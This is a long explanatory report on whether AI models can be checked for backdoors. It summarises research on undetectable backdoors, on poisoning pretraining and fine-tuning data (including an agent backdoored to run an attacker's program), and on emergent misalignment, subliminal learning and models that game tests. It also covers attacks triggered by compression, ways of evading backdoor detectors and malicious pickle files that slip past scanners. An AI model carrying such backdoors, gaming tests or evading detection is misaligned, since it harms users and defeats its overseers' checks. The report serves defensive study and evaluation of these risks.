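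In one respect, a neural network should be easier to check than programs in general. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what programs do, however long it runs. But a network whose inputs have limited precision has a finite number of possible inputs, and an inspector could in principle try them all. In practice this would take too long, as it would to try every possible encryption key, because even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10^1,888 possible versions.

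### How far the proofs reach

The proofs establish that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not how often anyone plants one, so they don't change p, the probability before the check. A bank with good reasons to trust its supplier still has those reasons, but it can't add to them by inspecting the model.

The models are also a long way from those that most companies use. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the random-feature result as a proof of concept, since training normally adjusts every layer of a network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a further weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently construct stronger attacks on the model than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special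 power. (This is poor comfort for the bank, whose model anyone can fool.)

Several results from 2026 extend the theory to more realistic networks, though each has a limitation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The attack adds a backdoor and random noise to some of the weights, and the proof compares the resulting model with a clean model that has received the same kind of noise. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because under their conditions the clean model with noise gives the same answers as the original, so any detector that flagged it as backdoored would be wrong.

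That is a good argument against a perfect detector, but a buyer may not need one. A buyer who could recognise the added noise could reject every model containing it and lose few honest suppliers. Eggen and colleagues insert a backdoor into image classifiers without adding this noise, but they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. This is possible because honestly trained networks of this type also have pairs of different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Nobody can find those pairs efficiently, but a dishonest trainer can build the network around a pair they already know.

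The network can have many layers, but the first must be random, compress the input and stay fixed during training, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The guarantee gets weaker as the first layer compresses less. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, that layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. Bogdanov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how detectable a backdoor would be with a layer of that size.

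A 2024 proof for language models, by Kalavasis and colleagues, uses program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for disguising how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, and point out that even the models without a backdoor in the comparison must contain obfuscated programs. None of these proofs covers the language models that companies deploy, so researchers have to measure by experiment how often inspection finds a backdoor in them.

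### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it, most obviously by training the model a little more in the hope of disrupting whatever is hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a firm can prevent this by putting three copies of the network side by side and having them vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one vote, so it never changes the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of tiny changes to it. Because those changes have no effect here, the extra training leaves the model exactly as it was. However, an inspector who saw the weights might well notice the three copies.

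Another option is smoothing, which means running the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. It can neutralise a backdoor whose changes to the input are small compared with the noise. But a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and adding ever more noise to counter this will eventually make the model useless.

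*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more reliable method for some tasks. It compares the method to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Suppose the right answer is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The defender wants the answer for an input that an attacker may have tampered with. Instead of asking the model about that input, the defender asks about two other points on a random line through it, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is a typical random input. The model is accurate on nearly all typical inputs, so both answers are probably right. If the points are 8 and 9 units away in the same direction and the answers are 18 and 19, the answer for the input itself should be 10. The defender repeats this with many lines and takes the median, so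 a few bad answers can't do much harm.

This works whatever the attacker did to the model, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the buyer can test with a modest number of labelled examples. But it makes the results less precise. In the example above, errors of 0.1 in the two answers can become an error of 1.7, and in the basic method the possible error grows in proportion to the number of input variables. For polynomials it grows much faster.

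Another version produces a whole clean model for certain yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree could perform. In every case, the buyer has to know that the true answers have, at least approximately, the required mathematical form. Nobody has a formula of this kind for whether a piece of code is secure or a summary is faithful. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and list finding broader classes of tasks as an open problem.

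### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that a network meets a written requirement for every input in some range. A typical requirement is that changing each pixel of a particular picture by at most two shades never changes the label. The verifier calculates bounds on the values each unit could take, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as whether a certain ReLU unit outputs zero or not. Each unit it splits can double the number of cases.

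Researchers have long tested verifiers on a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden units, where the requirements concern which way to turn. Verifiers have also handled image classifiers with millions of weights, usually for very small changes to one picture at a time. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. A year later, the organisers still set out to compare scalability and speed, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

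A successful proof is much better evidence than a clean scan because it covers every case within its range. That range doesn't include a backdoor that changes pixels by three shades, or one that works only on other pictures. Somebody also has to write down the requirement, which is feasible for "the label stays the same" but not, so far, for "the assistant never writes insecure code" when the trigger could be any phrase.

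The theorems on undetectable backdoors also limit verification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool, and a firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A correct verifier will never certify a backdoored classifier, because a small change does fool it. But an efficient verifier must certify clean and backdoored classifiers at nearly the same rate, so a verifier that is both correct and efficient will fail to certify nearly all the clean ones too. The bank would therefore almost never get assurance from such a verifier, even when its classifier is clean.

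## Experiments with poisoned data and hidden behaviour

In experiments, researchers deliberately corrupt a language model or its training data and compare the resulting model with a clean one. Because they know which model has the flaw, they can measure how often a check finds it.

In most of these experiments, the two models differ only in their training data or weights, so static analysis and searches for known vulnerabilities would give the same results for both. Checking the file's hash wouldn't help either, because a matching hash shows only that the file is the one its publisher released.

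### How many documents it takes

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of the text comes from the public web, where attackers can publish too. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to supply more of it.

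Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained a model three times for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

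With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The trigger raised the text's perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, they should have needed more than 5,000. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

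The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. How often the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance, but people often quote the figure of 250 documents without saying so. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They also put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer's filters would have caught them. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive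 the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Researchers had already shown that some backdoors survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully in tests but harmfully when the prompt contained a cue such as the current year. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, such a cue looks innocent, and the models pass standard safety evaluations. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one of them, training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning,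 which an outsider who can only publish web pages cannot do.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what an outsider could achieve by poisoning pretraining data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

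In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in an ordinary request. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent read, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model.

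Models trained without the poison never issued the command. The poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability. Testing straight after pretraining would also have missed the backdoor, which rarely worked at that stage because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them that format.

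This answers one of the questions that Souly and colleagues left open, but the 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still produced the command on 1.4% of requests, but that figure comes from a single model, and another model with 20 times as much poison produced it on only 0.8%. The malicious command was always the same, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether poisoned web pages could teach a model more flexible behaviour, such as adding a suitable vulnerability to the program it is editing. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate rose with model size, but they lacked the resources to test that.

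The number of poisoned examples was again decisive in *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents' use of tools. But when poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the model misbehaved with or without the trigger, which makes an attack easy to detect.

### Bad behaviour that nobody planted

A model can also acquire bad behaviour that is much broader than anything in its training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment.

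Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same tasks did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code without being asked.

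A static analyser might have flagged the insecure code if someone had run it on the training examples rather than on the company's own software. But researchers also use bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows, and a static analyser would find nothing in that data.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code with two models from OpenAI and two from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the insecure code made all four less aligned. The strength of the effect varies a good deal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions.

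*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once largely because of the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how common or lasting the effect is, though it doesn't make the original result wrong.

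More worryingly for anyone relying on safety tests, a model can appear fixed when it isn't. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to answer in a short code template that resembled the code examples in the training data. With only 20% insecure code in that data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2% of the time.

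The code template worked like a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. The legitimate-purpose data had a similar effect on GPT-4.1. Models trained on it seemed aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

Further training helps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that training on well-behaved examples left little misalignment in most cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code, and its rate of misaligned answers with the code template fell to 0.41%. This was a large improvement, though still about ten times the rate without the template. A developer who tests only with the standard questions can't tell whether further training has removed the problem or whether other prompts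 would still trigger it.

### Data that looks harmless

A model can pick up an unwanted trait from its training data even if the developer, or another model, has read the data and removed anything suspicious. In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned it. Asked for its favourite animal, it might reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in a small open model.

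Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment in a similar way to the harmless love of cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) extended the effect from numbers to ordinary prose by training student models on faithful paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference, so the meaning of the text evidently did not carry the trait.

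Filters that look for meaning are therefore at a disadvantage. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive them. The researchers removed every example that matched any of about 100 search patterns for a given topic. They then had an AI model that had been told how the attack worked rate each remaining example three times, and removed any example that it rated as even slightly suspicious. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it, isn't reliable either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise found that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

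Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, though the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. A company that trains its model on text from an unrelated model therefore faces less risk from it. The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

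*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also reports that the trait can disappear if the developer's instructions to the model differ between training and testing. This makes the trait less of a threat in use but easier to miss in a test.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a poison instead of diluting it. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. Fine-tuning a student model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists had no visible effect. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German and never did so for other names.

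Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can link German to either. Training mostly links German to the task, which is more prominent, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the German teacher, which rules out the task and leaves only the name to link to German.

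The researchers express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows in conversation when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / [1 + b/P + b/(a + qC)]

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and b represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and b to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to about 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at about 3%.

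The formula's results resemble the measured 0% and 72%, but this doesn't prove the formula is right, because the researchers chose its constants. The formula also correctly predicts that unrelated data won't produce the effect. When they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. The formula does not explain why a second model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them. The same model could learn German through full fine-tuning as well as through LoRA, which is evidence against subliminal learning being purely a LoRA effect. In most of the full fine-tuning runs, however, the German later faded.

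The effect also occurs outside German and subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the test used to judge its work, with an instruction that encouraged this. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples showed gaming and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it stayed at 4.5%. An image classifier trained on mislabelled digits showed the same pattern.

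A company might check a dataset it has bought by training a trial model on that dataset alone. This check would almost never detect a poison of this kind, and the company may create the backdoor itself when it adds its own clean data. To find the backdoor, the company would have to train the trial model on the full mixture and test it with the name Michael. These experiments used small models and poisons the researchers made themselves, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

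### The file that was checked and the file that runs

Large models need a lot of memory, so people often compress them before use. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. Rounding to one decimal place, for example, turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. Many different models can therefore turn into the same compressed model, and some of them may behave differently from it. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone compresses it.

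*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with a coding model. At full precision, 82.6% of the model's code was secure, but this fell to less than 3% after compression to 8 bits per weight. Users compress the model on their own machines, after any checks by the site that hosts it.

That attack worked on simple rounding methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to GGUF, a more complicated family of formats that Ollama and other popular programs use. They tested three models in nine GGUF formats. The difference between the full-precision and compressed versions was as much as 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

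The published file matches its hash and contains no malicious code, and the compression program works as intended. Even a thorough test of the model's behaviour gives a false result if the tester uses the full-precision version. To catch at least the behaviour that shows up on ordinary requests, a company should test the model in the exact format in which it will run, and test again if it changes the format.

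### How well backdoor detectors work

Most of these flaws would show up if the tester used the right prompt. Detectors try to find a backdoor without knowing that prompt. From 2020 the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded TrojAI, a large programme to work on this problem. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but did better as models got larger.

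Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The programme also found that models can develop "natural" backdoors by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A detector may therefore raise an alarm about a model that nobody has tampered with, and the alarm isn't obviously false, because attackers might be able to exploit natural backdoors too. Reese and colleagues considered the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

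Microsoft has since reported better results with a scanner for language models. Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to output some of this text and picks out phrases that might be triggers. It then tries each phrase in a prompt and checks whether the model focuses on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether its answer becomes unusually predictable. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour, but does need access to the weights.

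*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. If 10% of models had such a backdoor, and the scanner detected 88% of them and never raised false alarms, a clean scan would reduce the chance of such a backdoor from 10% to about 1.3%. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner never raises false alarms, because a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

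The sensitivity applies only to backdoors like those in the test. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which takes a different form each time, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

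Another assumption is that a trigger needn't be exact. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase, sometimes a single token, was often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search much easier. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could work too. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect. The trigger also may not be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, or when several short pieces of text have appeared at different points in a conversation.

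Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that makes no assumption about memorised data. They take a public model they believe to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the prompts that produce the largest differences in internal activity.

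In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method ranked the prompts about Harry Potter first out of 518 groups, although merely mentioning the books didn't set off the backdoor. The method gave some signal for all eight backdoored models in the study and worked well on a model that deliberately did badly in multiple-choice tests. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

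This detector depends on trying prompts similar in meaning to the trigger, so it can't be expected to find an arbitrary password, which no other prompt closely resembles in meaning. The researchers also deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near a trigger, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would with random prompts.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that evasion ruins the backdoor, but in one version it still worked on 48% of triggers while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st. An attacker might well accept a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who looked only at the top ten groups would miss it. The researchers do warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model safe.

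### Catching the behaviour when it happens

A defender may do better to watch the model while it is running, when the trigger is present and doesn't have to be guessed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes, which are simple formulas that compute a warning score from a model's internal activity. In tests on models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, a case where the model was about to misbehave would score higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time. The researchers who developed the probes didn't need examples of the trigger, but they tested the probes on backdoors planted for research, and an attacker might design one that the probes miss.

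Recognising a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German when given a known trigger. Some features of the models' internal activity showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but didn't necessarily control the switch. Specialised training can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger, which is progress since *Sleeper Agents*. But Reese and colleagues report that defenders still can't be certain a treated model is clean.

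Companies can also limit the harm from backdoored agents without understanding the model. Whatever the trigger, the agent in the experiment by Hu and colleagues had to issue a command before it could do any damage. They recommend running agents in isolation with as few privileges as possible, and requiring a person's approval for risky commands. Ordinary security checks can test these limits, as they can test the designs that limit prompt injection. The person has to see the actual commands, because in *SilentCall* the agent's reply to the user was the same whether or not the backdoor had been activated. These limits do little for a company that uses a model to write code or give advice, because the harm is then in the answer itself.

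## Tests of model file scanners and of users' trust in them

Testing how a model behaves requires loading it, and loading some model files runs any code an attacker has put in them. Model file scanners look for such code beforehand. Several teams have measured how well these scanners work, and one has also asked users how much they trust the safeguards around shared models.

### Why loading a file can run code

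A pickle file stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it, which a small interpreter in Python carries out one at a time. According to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the risky instructions import a Python function by name, call it with arguments from the file, or change an existing object. A harmless file might import a function that creates an array, call it with the array's dimensions, and then fill in the weights. A malicious file can import the function that runs operating system commands and call it with the attacker's command. The command runs during loading, before the user has given the model any input.

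Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions, only arrays of numbers and a description of their names, shapes and types, so the loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. The loader may still have a bug, as Ollama's did, but the format has no way to specify a command for it to run. However, the numbers aren't a complete model. The user also needs code that defines the model's layers, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that getting that code from a stranger brings back the same risk.

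Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All were less than about a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of these repositories (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face scans pickle files automatically, but 685 of the files had no valid scan result.

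### How a scanner decides

The simplest scanners read the instructions without running them and check the functions the file would import against a list. A denylist contains dangerous functions, and the scanner allows any function that isn't on it. ModelScan works mainly this way. An attacker needs only one dangerous function that is missing from the list.

An allowlist contains harmless functions, and the scanner flags everything else. Fickling uses an allowlist, but its default list has only a few basic functions, so it flags almost every real model. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist with a denylist.

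Better lists can't fully solve the problem, because the same function may be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. One example is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it, but many harmless versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, use it too. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

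A scanner can instead trace what the file would do. DITTO, a tool by Qin and colleagues, follows the file's instructions in a simulated interpreter and records each risky step without carrying it out. It then discards the routine steps, leaving two of 258 in one malicious file, and asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like an attack.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) developed ModelShield, which loads and runs the model in an isolated process. It records the model's requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns, such as reading a file of credentials and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. How the attacker disguised the code makes little difference, but ModelShield can detect the code only if it runs during the test. It can therefore miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input.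 It also misses attacks written for Windows because it runs on Linux.

### How often the scanners are right

Three teams tested scanners in 2026. Ali and Case used 84 files that an earlier project, PickleBall, had labelled malicious, as well as 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 malicious files, most of them also from PickleBall, and 959 harmless ones. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, created 3,000 malicious files using three new ways to evade scanners. The table shows the share of malicious files that each scanner flagged. The percentages for the DITTO benchmark leave out files that the scanner couldn't read.

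| Scanner | PickleBall (84 files) | DITTO benchmark (92) | Found on Hugging Face (41) | ShadowPickle (3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 92% | 29% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 94% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Fickling | 2% | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | not tested | 93% | not tested |
| ModelShield | 56% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | 100% | not tested | not tested |

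PickleScan detected all the malicious PickleBall files but none of those made by Pradhan and colleagues, who designed their files to evade scanners. The PickleBall files had been public for some time, so scanner developers could have adjusted their lists to catch them. A clean result from PickleScan or ModelScan is no evidence that a file is free of the attacks Pradhan and colleagues designed.

The ShadowPickle figures have limits too. For each method, the researchers spread only 20 pieces of malicious code over 1,000 models, so the 3,000 files are far from 3,000 independent tests. The attacks also require the victim to install or download something besides the model file. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has a restricted loader that is on by default and refuses functions outside a short allowlist. The loader stopped 68% of the files. ModelTracer, which runs a file and watches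 what it does, caught 89%. Fickling caught them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of the harmless models, but this is a poor measure of false alarms because the researchers picked models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face. Four of the site's five scanners flagged none of the three methods. The fifth, the site's own version of PickleScan, flagged two, although the downloadable version had missed all three.

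The 2% figure for Fickling is strange. Ali and Case report that it couldn't parse PyTorch's archives and that it flagged all 252 harmless files in the same test, so every file it passed was malicious. Qin and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the same files, found that it caught nearly all the malicious ones. The two teams presumably ran the tool or counted its failures differently, so neither figure reliably indicates how well it would do elsewhere.

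ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 PickleBall files but raised no false alarms. Twenty-three of the missed files ran without doing harm, and most of those printed a message. Nine needed software that the test machine lacked or were written for Windows, four failed before doing anything, and one contained no malicious code. Ali and Case argue that ModelShield flagged all the malicious behaviour it observed. But a user would probably want to know that a stranger's file can run commands, even if it only prints a message. ModelShield's score of 100% in the Hugging Face column is uninformative because the column consists of models that ModelShield found.

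DITTO had the best scores. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%) per run, while PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read. But Qin and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and it includes a class of attack that they discovered. There were only two samples of that class, and ModelScan missed both. The set of malicious files is also small, so a scanner that missed 3% of such files would still catch all 92 about one time in 16.

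DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. When the researchers substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 files, mostly harmless demonstrations, while with a Gemini model it made no mistakes. An attacker could also try prompt injection on the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, but the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might work.

### False alarms and rare attacks

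In an earlier test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. That sample included 21 files that Hugging Face had already labelled unsafe. Without them, PickleScan flagged 156 of 685, or 23%.

Such false alarm rates matter because malicious files are rare. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 recent models from three sites and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. To check what ModelShield had missed, they ran the list-based scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, but manual inspection found that only eight (1.4%) were malicious, and ModelShield had already caught five of those. Many people would stop investigating after a few hundred false alarms.

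The same rarity makes a clean result look more impressive than it is. If 8 in 10,000 models are malicious, a model picked at random is almost certainly free of malicious code before any scan. A scanner that catches 56% of attacks lowers the figure to about 4 in 10,000. Most of the reassurance comes from the low starting probability, which doesn't apply to someone who has received a link from a stranger. Malicious models are rare, but one of the 41 files, which gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. It was presented as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes.

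### Loaders advertised as safer

Digregorio and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, examined how five popular machine learning frameworks load models and how five sharing sites protect their users. Hugging Face was the only site with documented scanning. The researchers concentrated on two loaders that restore a complete model and are presented as secure: the "safe mode" of Keras, a neural network framework, and Skops, a library for models made with scikit-learn. Both mainly avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a plain text format for data.

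The researchers studied the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each loader. All six let a model file run an attacker's code. JSON itself can't run anything, but these loaders read the names of Python functions from the file and call those functions, so safety depends on which names the loaders accept.

Keras accepted functions that had nothing to do with neural networks. After its developers restricted the loader to a set of trusted modules, the researchers found that a file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. They also found that safe mode silently did nothing when the user loaded an older type of file.

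Skops requires users to approve any unfamiliar components before it loads a file. Two of its flaws allowed the loader to run something other than what the user had approved. The third was in a feature for writing model cards (documents that describe a model). If the file wasn't in the expected format, the feature switched to a pickle-based loader without warning.

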